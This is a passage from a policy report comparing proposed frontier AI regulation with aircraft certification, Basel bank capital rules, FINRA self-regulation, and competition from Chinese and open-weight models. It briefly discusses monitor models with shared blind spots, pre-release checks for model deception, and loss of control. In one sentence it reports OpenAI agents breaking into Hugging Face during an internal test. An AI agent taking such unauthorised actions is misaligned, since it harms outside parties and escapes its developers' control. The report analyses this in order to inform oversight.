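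The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, according to CAPA's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021). A company can therefore comply with a demanding procedure and still produce a dangerous aircraft.

Competition can weaken a rule by giving companies more reason to pressure their inspectors, which makes violations less likely to be found. Suppose a manufacturer can fix a flaw early for $500 million, or hide it and pay $1 billion for repairs and delays if an inspector finds it. If an independent inspector has a 90% chance of finding the flaw, hiding it costs $900 million on average, so the manufacturer fixes it. If the inspector is an employee with a deadline and the chance falls to 30%, hiding it seems to cost only $300 million. The manufacturer may then hide the flaw even though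 the law is the same, especially if its managers underestimate the chance of a crash.

Congress tightened the delegation rules in 2020. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight, and the FAA stopped Boeing from building more than 38 MAXs a month. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. This resembles pacing, because Boeing had to satisfy a regulator about quality before it could speed up. But the limit applied only to Boeing, and Airbus could build as many aircraft as it liked, so the restraint was not mutual.

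### Testing a model like an aircraft

Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (University of California, Berkeley, 2020) was an early attempt to draw lessons for AI from aviation. Hunt interviewed experts on the industry's use of AI and found little evidence of a race to the bottom on safety and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. But he was studying companies that put AI into aircraft under strict rules, and frontier developers face no equivalent rules. More recently, Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* also presented the airlines as an example for the AI industry.

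In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that the government regulate frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Government staff or authorised private organisations would test each model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a plan under which the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

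The comparison with aircraft is weakest on standards. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can fly a billion test hours, so engineers measure how often each part fails and combine the results. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation works only if the failures are independent and the system can cope with losing one sensor, which MCAS couldn't.

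AI developers have trouble meeting the first of those conditions. Suppose one model checks another's actions, and each misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous ones. Both miss only one in a million if their mistakes are independent, but they could still both miss 1 in 1,000 if the developer trained them on similar data and they have the same blind spots. Anthropic concedes in the framework it published with the essay that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". Amodei also warns, from the company's experience with its own safety policy, that requirements that hardly matter can take up 95% of the effort.

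Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who has co-founded several AI companies, argues in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026) that testing before release is the wrong focus. A tester can't anticipate every task, tool and setting, including tools that don't exist yet. He would keep such tests as a baseline but rely mainly on continuous independent assessment of how AI behaves in use, with legal protection for companies that disclose incidents in good faith.

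Aviation already combines approval before use with continuous assessment. The FAA certifies an aircraft before it enters service, and since 2018 every scheduled American airline has also needed a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks in daily operation. Stoica borrows the term for his proposal. Continuous assessment suits frequent, limited harms, but it is a poor defence against a biological attack because the first event observed could be the disaster itself.

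AI also differs from aviation in its accident data. To show with 95% confidence that a model causes some harm in fewer than one in a million uses, a tester needs about 3 million uses without that harm. A popular chatbot might reach that number within hours, so developers can learn about common failures faster than airlines can. But developers learn little from ordinary use about what a skilled terrorist could do with the model. Lessons about one model also go out of date much sooner than lessons about a type of aircraft.

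Customers also put more pressure on aircraft manufacturers than on AI developers to make safe products. People who fly on an unsafe aircraft risk their own lives, and the MAX crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars, though the prospect of such losses didn't prevent the crashes. A company that uses an AI model to write software has less reason to pay for a safer one, because it may be in no more danger than anyone else if the model helps a stranger make a weapon. AI regulators would have to make up for that missing pressure, even though they would have weaker standards and less relevant data than the FAA has.

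They would also have to avoid repeating the FAA's mistake with Boeing. The outside evaluators in Anthropic's framework would be more independent than Boeing's inspectors were. But the framework makes random assignment of evaluators optional, so an evaluator who wanted more work from a developer might feel some of the same pressure.

Aircraft certification is also based on the assumption that the main danger begins when passengers board. A test flight endangers few people besides the crew. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check before release would have come too late. The principles Amodei proposed in November, which also cover training and internal use, address that danger better than his comparison with aircraft does.

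## What banking and securities regulation show

On 26 June 2007, the heads of several large banks had dinner with officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Henry Paulson, then Treasury secretary, writes in his memoir *On the Brink* (2010) that the bankers disliked how risky lending had become but felt competition forced them to join in. According to Paulson, Charles Prince, who ran Citigroup, asked whether regulators could order the banks not to take all these risks.

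Two weeks later, Prince said in a newspaper interview that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". Evans (2010) dates the remark to 10 July in *Then and now*. By early November, Citigroup faced losses of $8 billion on mortgage securities, and Prince had resigned.

In April 2010, Prince testified to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to investigate the crash. He said he had been talking about loans for private-equity buyouts, that Citigroup could not have stopped making them unilaterally, and that he had asked regulators to curb the risk across the industry. The commission's vice-chairman compared him to a lemming. Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent when risk* (2010) doubts that he made this request. Paulson's memoir supports Prince, and Paulson had no obvious reason to help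 him. But the memoir came out two months before the testimony, so the accounts may not be independent.

### Why one bank kept dancing

Prince compared a bank to a baseball team whose players have no contracts (Foley, 2010, *Citigroup bosses under fire for role in credit meltdown*). If Citigroup had stopped making buyout loans for a year, its bankers would have left for banks that were still making them.

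Suppose these loans earn a bank $500 million a year, and replacing the team that makes them would cost $1 billion. If one bank alone stops making them for a year, its team leaves and it loses $1.5 billion. If every bank stops, the team has no better job to leave for, and each bank loses only $500 million. An order covering all the banks would remove two-thirds of the cost of restraint, even before counting any penalty.

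Amodei thinks caution helps an AI company compete for staff. In Prince's account, caution made it harder for a bank to compete for staff, presumably because bankers earned their bonuses by making deals. Whether caution helps AI developers hire depends on whether researchers care more about safety or about working on the most capable model.

The order Prince wanted concerned buyout loans, though, and mortgage securities ruined Citigroup. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Charles Prince* (2010), the transcript of an interview with its staff, he says he didn't learn until September 2007 that the bank held the most dangerous of these securities. Even if regulators had granted his request in June, Citigroup would still have been in serious trouble.

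He also told the staff that Citigroup's consumer business had refused for several years to make exotic mortgages and had lost revenue as a result. So a bank could give up some business without its competitors doing the same. But another part of Citigroup was offering outside mortgage lenders credit lines that the interviewer totaled at more than $11 billion. Prince hadn't approved them and didn't know whether they paid for exotic loans. A company can keep a promise in one department while another takes a similar risk, which would be a problem for AI developers' promises too.

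### A common rule for bank capital

Banks already had a common rule on risk, which limited how much they could lend relative to their capital. A bank's capital is mostly its shareholders' money. If a bank makes $100 of loans using $92 borrowed from depositors and others, its capital is $8. If borrowers fail to repay $5, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors are safe. If they fail to repay $10, the bank can't pay everyone back.

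A capital requirement also limits growth. Under an 8% requirement, a bank needs another $800 million of capital to make another $10 billion of ordinary loans. This is the closest equivalent in finance to Amodei's pacing principle, under which AI capabilities could grow only if safety improved to match.

A country that raises its capital requirement alone puts its banks at a disadvantage. If shareholders expect a 15% return and depositors 7%, a bank with 4% capital needs to earn $7.32 a year on a $100 loan to satisfy both groups, while a bank with 8% capital needs $7.64. On a loan of $1 billion, the difference is $3.2 million a year, enough for a large company to switch banks. Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argue in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013) that bankers exaggerate this cost, since shareholders should accept a lower return from a safer bank. But regulators in the 1980s took the bankers'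 concern seriously.

American banks had lent heavily to Latin American governments that stopped paying their debts in 1982. The next year, Congress told regulators to strengthen capital requirements and to seek similar rules abroad. American bankers were especially worried about Japanese banks, which held less capital and were winning a growing share of international lending. Supervisors from a dozen rich countries, who met regularly in Basel, Switzerland, discussed a common standard for years without agreeing on one.

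In January 1987, American regulators and the Bank of England announced that they had agreed on a standard. New York and London were the two leading international banking centres, so banks from other countries had to consider how failing to meet the standard would affect their business there. This gave Japan and the other countries a strong reason to join and help write the final version, the Basel Accord of July 1988.

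The accord required international banks to have capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. At least half had to be core capital, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. The weights were meant to reflect how risky each type of asset was:

| Asset | Weight | Capital needed for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds of a rich country's government | 0% | None |
| Loan to a bank in a rich country | 20% | $1.6 million |
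| Home mortgages | 50% | $4 million |
| Loan to a company | 100% | $8 million |

The accord was not a treaty, and the committee in Basel couldn't fine anybody. Each government made the standard binding on its own banks.

### Who gained from the accord

Ethan Kapstein's *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989) describes regulators who wanted safer banks but feared making them less competitive. On this reading, a common standard let every country impose safety rules that it would not have imposed alone. Bank regulation then looks like an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma that an agreement solved.

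In *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue that American politicians faced voters who wanted stricter rules after the Latin American crisis and banks that didn't want to pay for them. An international rule let the politicians satisfy the voters while moving some of the cost to Japanese banks. Japan would have preferred no agreement but accepted one because losing access to American and British markets would have been worse.

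If they are right, neither of the report's two games describes Japan's situation, because Japan did not prefer mutual restraint to the existing competition. The United States and Britain changed Japan's choices with a threat. The same could happen in AI if a few companies or governments wrote a standard and made it a condition of access to their markets. Even if everyone eventually signed, that would not show that everyone was better off.

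Patricia Jackson and colleagues reported in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (1999) that the average capital ratio at major banks in the participating countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. The average was already above 8% at the start, so the rule forced only the weaker banks to change. Jackson and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the increase came from the accord and how much from investors who wanted safer banks.

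In *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996), John Wagster studied how bank shares in seven countries responded to news about the negotiations. Shareholders in Japanese banks gained about 32% in total, and he concluded that the accord had failed to remove those banks' cost advantage. If Washington meant the accord to burden Japanese banks, investors evidently didn't expect it to succeed.

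One likely reason is a concession that Japan won. Japanese banks owned many shares in other companies, and the accord let them count 45% of the unrealised gains as capital. A bank whose shares had risen from ¥100 billion to ¥500 billion could count ¥180 billion of the increase. This was very generous while the Tokyo stock market was booming. But after 1989 the market lost more than half its value, much of this capital disappeared, and Japanese banks cut back their lending abroad. Wagster measured what investors expected in the 1980s, so his results don't include the fall in the market or its effects.

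### Moving loans off the balance sheet

The accord required banks to hold 8% capital against a loan to a company, however safe or risky the company was, so a bank could increase its return by selling safe loans and keeping risky ones. Banks also found ways to keep a risk without holding the capital for it, which economists call regulatory arbitrage.

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of loans to companies, for which it needs $800 million of capital. It sells the loans to a conduit, a separate legal entity that the bank manages. The conduit pays for them by issuing commercial paper, debt due within weeks or months. Investors buy the paper because the bank promises to lend the conduit money if the conduit can't sell new paper to repay the old.

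The bank has kept most of the risk, but until 2004 American rules required no capital for such a promise if it lasted less than a year. After 2004 they required a tenth of the usual amount, or $80 million. That leaves the bank with $720 million of spare capital, enough to support another $9 billion of loans.

Now suppose investors become nervous and stop buying the paper. The bank has to pay for the whole $10 billion. If the loans have lost 5% of their value, it loses $500 million, more than six times the capital it set aside.

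Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez report in *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013) that commercial banks had moved $1.3 trillion of assets into conduits before the crisis. Banks with less capital were more likely to use guarantees that reduced their capital requirement. When investors fled in 2007, the banks bore most of the losses, not the people who had bought the conduits' commercial paper.

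Citigroup had made similar promises, known as liquidity puts. They totalled $24.5 billion, according to an internal presentation from September 2007. On 4 November the bank disclosed $55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, including the puts. A month earlier it had said the exposure was no more than $13 billion.

Official capital ratios gave little warning in 2008. Andrew Kuritzkes and Hal Scott (2009) looked at five large American institutions that failed or had to find a buyer that year, including Lehman Brothers and Washington Mutual. Each institution's last reported capital ratio was between 12.3% and 16.1%, well above the 8% minimum.

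Regulators then tightened the rules. In 2010 the Basel committee more than doubled the minimum for common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first, from 2% to 4.5%, and added a 2.5% buffer. It also introduced a minimum ratio that ignores the risk weights and counts many promises that banks keep off their balance sheets. American regulators stopped exempting conduits in the same year, so the bank in the example would now need the full $800 million.

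AI developers could use the same trick. During Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, a company could let a contractor build on its newest model and then buy the contractor's results. The company would comply with the rule's wording and lose little time. A law could prevent this by restricting what anyone does with the model on the developer's behalf, as the later banking rules counted a bank's promises as well as its loans. SB 53 already includes affiliates' revenue in its test for which developers are large.

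The timing is less encouraging, because regulation at this pace would be far too slow for AI. The accord took 18 months to negotiate after the American and British announcement, and banks then had over four more years to comply. Regulators closed the conduit loophole only after the crisis.

### How FINRA governs stockbrokers

Governments write the rules on bank capital, but American stockbrokers write many of their own rules through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members while a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

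Congress set up the arrangement in the 1930s. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted exchanges to take the lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the government has gradually taken over more of the work, especially since 1975, when Congress gave the SEC wider power to approve and change the rules.

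FINRA's membership is compulsory in practice, since almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. FINRA counted more than 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered individuals in 2025. As Thomas explains, it works like this:

- **Money:** Fees from the industry pay for FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's own.
- **Board:** A majority of the directors must be independent of the industry.
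- **Rules:** FINRA can put minor changes into effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes need public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months.
- **Enforcement:** FINRA examines its members and can fine them, make them compensate customers, suspend them or bar them for good. They can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court.

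Because membership is compulsory, a broker that dislikes the standards can't leave and carry on trading. The Frontier Model Forum and the chemical industry's programme could not stop members from leaving and staying in business. Each broker can also spend money on protecting customers knowing that its competitors have the same duty.

### When the industry's referee looked away

An industry body can also help its members coordinate against the public. In 1994, William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 large stocks on Nasdaq, a market run by FINRA's predecessor. Dealers then quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the stocks they almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares therefore paid at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap had been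 one eighth.

The SEC concluded in 1996 that the predecessor had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits. Thomas considers the scandal a useful lesson because it led the SEC to require more public representatives on the board. But two professors, not the body's own enforcement staff, exposed the practice, and they used published prices to do it. Outsiders have no comparable data on what happens inside AI companies.

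More recent critics think FINRA is too lenient. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, who says some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. If proper supervision costs a firm $20 million a year, and skipping it leads to a $5 million fine every second year, the firm saves an average of $17.5 million a year by breaking the rules. Kahn also reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but applied the label to none in the first year, although a consulting firm thought at least 13 deserved it.

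Some brokers complain instead that FINRA has too many rules. According to The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*, a Republican bill would move FINRA's powers to the SEC, and the head of one financial technology company says the industry would prefer that because the SEC has fewer rules. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that FINRA simply does what brokers want. But an industry body can have too many rules and still punish serious violations too lightly.

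### Examiners who work at the bank

Large American banks have government examiners on their premises all year. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, assign teams to each bank. A bank can't refuse to show the examiners its records. The examiners can also order changes, unlike the evaluators at AI companies.

The best evidence that close supervision works comes from differences between the Federal Reserve's 12 districts. Supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each district, so a medium-sized bank may get a lot of attention in Minneapolis and much less in New York. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses this difference to compare similar banks. Those that got more attention had less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, but they didn't grow more slowly or earn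 less.

Even so, examiners have missed disasters. Prince told the commission's staff that regulators from several agencies were "fully embedded in our business" at Citigroup. According to American Banker's *No One Was Sleeping as Citi Slipped*, he blamed credit-rating agencies and complicated products at the April 2010 hearing, while the regulators criticised the bank. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on trades run from London. Senate investigators found that the bank had omitted important information about the trades from its reports to examiners.

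Examiners can also grow too close to the bankers they sit beside. After the crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to bankers and avoided confronting them. One employee told him this had set in after only three weeks. Supervisors now move examiners to a different bank every few years. An AI evaluator like METR could rotate its staff in the same way if enough companies took part.

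Someone still has to act on the problems examiners find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks.

When regulators do act, they can make a company's growth depend on its controls. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve forbade the bank to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its management. The limit lasted more than seven years. A bank's assets are easier to measure than an AI model's capability, which helped the Fed enforce the limit. But like the FAA's limit on Boeing, it left competitors free to expand.

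Banks would also know more about their rivals than AI developers would. A bank generally cannot legally reveal its supervisory rating, so other banks never see it, but they can rely instead on the capital ratio that every bank publishes each quarter. AI developers have no comparable number for their rivals.

### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body for AI modelled on FINRA. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes a body that the industry would mostly pay for and the federal government would oversee. Its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community.

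The body would choose a set of capability tests and update them regularly, perhaps every quarter at first. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from. Its developer would share it up to 30 days before release with reviewers, who would look for signs of deception and for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the situation became serious enough.

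The idea won unusually broad support. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and Altman and Musk each called it thoughtful. Even Sacks saw merit in it as an alternative to direct government regulation. According to Kahn, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering such a body under the SEC. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a bad idea. Hassabis had hoped to have the body running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), but in early December it was still a proposal.

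Amodei's proposed agency, by contrast, could block releases from its first day (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Both men, and Altman, want outsiders to test frontier models before release (Constantin, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, 2026). They differ mostly over how much power the government should have.

### What a voluntary start would leave out

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research organisation, accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews but wants a precise timetable for making them compulsory. While reviews are voluntary, the developers that most need checking would have the strongest reason to opt out. A developer that agreed to a 30-day review would lose the four-week lead that was worth $400 million in the earlier example, and a rival could skip the review.

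A voluntary body would find it even harder to arrange a slowdown. FINRA can set common standards for competitors without breaking antitrust law because Congress created the system and the SEC supervises the rules. Until Congress created a similar system for AI, laboratories that agreed through the new body to slow down would face the same legal risk as if they had agreed privately. The main check in Hassabis's plan also comes just before release, which is too late to prevent an accident like OpenAI's in July.

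Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA enforces almost a century of securities law along with its own rules. An AI body would have hardly any federal law to enforce. Steele (2026), who used to work at the Treasury, likewise writes in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* that self-regulation can be one piece of AI regulation but never the whole. A supervised body also depends on a capable supervisor. Hundreds of employees left the SEC in 2025, according to The Daily Upside, and Krugman (2026), in *Dennis Kelleher of Better Markets*, describes an "ongoing demolition" of American financial regulation.

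### Money, membership and the power to say no

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to the way companies pay for their own credit ratings. That arrangement can go badly, as it did at Citigroup. Banks that put together mortgage securities paid the rating agencies to rate them. In a June 2007 presentation to the SEC, Citigroup said the agencies saw less than a 0.01% chance of default in its safest-looking mortgage securities, and that it had left those securities out of its total exposure for that reason.

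FINRA's members can't choose a more lenient regulator, so the fees they pay it are less of a problem than the fees paid to rating agencies were. An AI body with compulsory fees would have the same advantage. The Council's experts would go further and let companies pay only for shared testing equipment, not for deciding what counts as safe. They also warn that a body with early access to every laboratory's best model would be a prime target for spies.

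The small number of AI developers is a bigger difference. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members and thinks this would make them easier to watch, but it would also make them harder to punish. When FINRA expels a broker, the customers can move to one of thousands of others. If five laboratories shared the cost of a $500 million AI body equally, expelling one would cut off millions of users and remove a fifth of the body's budget. The members might therefore doubt that the body would ever expel anyone. Suspending a single model for a month is a more believable threat.

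The courts may limit that power as well. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case, because Congress can't simply hand government power to a private group. According to Cato, an AI body's orders may be unconstitutional if the government supervises it loosely, but the body may become as slow as an ordinary agency if the government supervises it closely.

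Cato proposes several small bodies, each under an agency that knows the subject. One for cyberattacks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological dangers to the health department. Private experts would write and run the tests, but the government would either make any decision to block a model or promptly review it before it took effect. This could work well for testing but seems poorly suited to pacing. A laboratory that slowed down would want to know that one authority could hold all its rivals to the same limit, and no existing agency is an obvious choice to oversee the danger of losing control of a model.

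The FRONTIER Act would supply some of the law that Hassabis's body lacks, but its power to suspend a model applies only in emergencies. A standards body that wanted its members to slow down before an emergency would still need their consent.

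## Rivals the rules do not reach: foreign developers and open models

A standards body that included every American AI lab would still have no power over DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, or over a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. An American law has the same limits. Under such a law, OpenAI could be confident that Anthropic and Google would hold back, but none of the three could be confident that developers abroad would.

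Those developers could overtake the Americans just by carrying on as before. A rule can also push work towards companies or countries it does not cover, which economists call leakage. Suppose a rule leads American companies to cancel $10 billion of training runs, and investors then spend $4 billion of that money on laboratories elsewhere. The leakage is 40%. If those laboratories create twice as much danger per dollar as the American companies would have, the move cancels 80% of the safety gained.

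### The objection and China's answer

In September 2026, President Trump called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that are already used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

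AI companies have made this argument too. In March 2025 OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Twenty months later it proposed shared limits on how capable AI systems should become, so it apparently no longer thinks competition with China rules out all restraint.

Foreign competition is a weak objection to rules that take developers little time. Reporting an accident takes a few hours, and a duty to protect models from thieves would help the United States keep its lead. Foreign competition is a much stronger objection to limits on the pace of development. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to register many chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public, but China's rules mostly concern content and do not limit how fast capabilities grow.

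In his September essay, Amodei tried to answer the objection by combining a slowdown with tighter restrictions on China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he wanted Washington to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to Chinese buyers, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres outside China. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Both complaints are about holding China back, so they don't show whether Chinese leaders would accept a slowdown that treated the two countries alike.

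### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model and change it. Users can also remove its safeguards with a little more training. A law can stop an American company from publishing a new open-weight model, but nobody can recall the copies of earlier models that people have already downloaded.

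Hassabis's proposed standards body could keep an untested Chinese model off American cloud services, but it couldn't stop someone from running a copy on their own machines.

The value of delaying a closed model depends on how far behind the open ones are. If OpenAI holds back a model that can help a novice break into a hospital's computers, the delay helps until an open model can do the same, but it protects few people if one already can.

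### How far behind the others are

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reported in January 2026 that Chinese AI models had lagged the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025, the group had estimated that the best open models were only about three months behind the best models of any kind.

These two figures are hard to reconcile, because many of the best open models are Chinese. The estimates use different methods and cover different periods, and either could be off by several months. Chinese models and open models also overlap only partly. Meta and OpenAI have published open models, which an American law could cover, and Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed.

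Tests of released models can also understate a lead. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for about four months in 2026, when it was further ahead than outsiders could measure. The estimates are now about a year old, and Amodei believes progress has sped up sharply since the summer because AI increasingly helps build its successors. But The Korea Times reports that Chinese models are just as capable as American ones by some measures.

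### How long a pause a lead allows

Suppose American developers are seven months ahead, meaning that Chinese developers working at their usual speed would need seven months to reach today's American level. If the Americans now work at a fraction *u* of their usual speed and the Chinese at a fraction *v* of theirs, the gap closes by *v* − *u* months every month. The Chinese catch up after 7/(*v* − *u*) months.

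| Speed of Chinese developers | If American developers pause | If American developers work at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Half the usual speed | 14 months | Never |
| Three-quarters | 9.3 months | 28 months |
| The usual speed | 7 months | 14 months |
| One and a half times | 4.7 months | 7 months |

If the lead were only four months instead of seven, every figure would shrink by three-sevenths. The same would happen if a government wanted to stay three months ahead, because it could use only four of the seven months.

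If Chinese developers keep working at their usual speed, American developers can pause for seven months, the length of their lead, before China catches up. That gives American safety researchers seven extra months. If the Americans work at half speed instead, China takes fourteen months to catch up, but the Americans make seven months of progress in that time, so the researchers again gain only seven. The Americans can't gain more time than their lead by spreading out the slowdown, unless they let China pass them.

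Amodei thinks an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A seven-month American lead can't provide that by itself. But if American developers worked at half speed and Chinese developers at three-quarters speed, the slowdown could last 28 months before the Chinese caught up, a gain of 14 months. If the Chinese instead worked at one and a half times their usual speed, perhaps because researchers and money had moved to China, they would catch up in seven months, and the slowdown would gain only three and a half.

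The objection therefore limits how long the United States can slow down alone, but a short slowdown can still leave it ahead. The objection also applies much more to national rules than to a delay by one company. Anthropic's six-week delay does not reduce the US lead if OpenAI and Google keep working.

### Chips and copying

Chinese developers might slow down for two reasons: they can't get enough chips, or they have fewer American advances to copy.

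Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it has an interest in saying this, but some of those companies have said much the same. According to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power to get the same results.

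More recent evidence is mixed. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy with a licence. Companies that badly needed chips would normally buy all they could. He attributes the weak orders to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that Chinese laboratories have responded to the shortage by making their models more efficient. The controls may therefore slow the laboratories now but leave them better prepared if everyone has to limit computing power.

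The Schiff–Banks bill is meant to combat copying, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's answers. Copying can bring a follower close to the leader, but the follower needs its own research to pass the leader. Chinese developers who rely on copying would therefore slow down as the gap closed, and a pause could last longer than the table suggests. To get that benefit, American companies would have to keep their new models out of copiers' reach. If they delayed only their next training runs and kept selling access to their newest models, copiers could keep training on those models' answers.

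### Deregulating in order to win

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, argues against the idea that a country becomes safer by dropping its safety rules to win the AI race. He calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it.

The first is that extra speed brings a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too fast for a lead to last, and cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is that rules greatly slow innovation. He answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and credits environmental standards with helping to create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. The third is that being first improves national security. In his view, a country without safeguards makes it easier for its enemies to produce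 propaganda and biological weapons, and may deploy systems that nobody can control. Heargues that when countries drop their rules for fear of one another, all of them become more vulnerable.

His first reply supports both sides. If a lead disappears within months, a country gains little lasting security by deregulating to get one, but a leader that pauses will also lose its position within months. His second reply is hard to reconcile with the studies of European privacy law, and a limit on pace is meant to slow development anyway. His third reply is the strongest because it doesn't depend on who is ahead, since a weapon that an AI model helped to design is just as deadly whichever country the model came from.

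### When a state would choose to stop

Even a selfish government might prefer to stop if it feared disaster enough. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that could build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost every economically relevant task. Each state either races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses, which carries none. Their choices depend on four quantities:

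- **The capability gap:** how far one state is ahead of the other.
- **The winner's advantage:** how much better it is to win than to lose safely, from 0 (no better) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- **The cost of losing control:** how bad a catastrophe would be for both states, if winning safely is worth 1. It can be much larger than 1.
- **Uncertainty:** how unsure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence, and whether anyone can.

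Four outcomes are possible.

| Outcome | What the states do | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe looks so costly that racing offers no real gain |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Both prefer a mutual pause but fear that the other will race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader fears catastrophe, while the follower fears it less and sees a chance to overtake |
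| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe, most often when they are nearly level |

In a simplified version, the states are level, winning is worth 1, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races while the other pauses is sure to win. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone gets 0.85 minus 15% of the harm from a catastrophe. It therefore does better to pause alongside its rival only if that harm would be more than 2.33 times the value of winning. If the rival races, pausing is never better, because the 15% risk is there either way.

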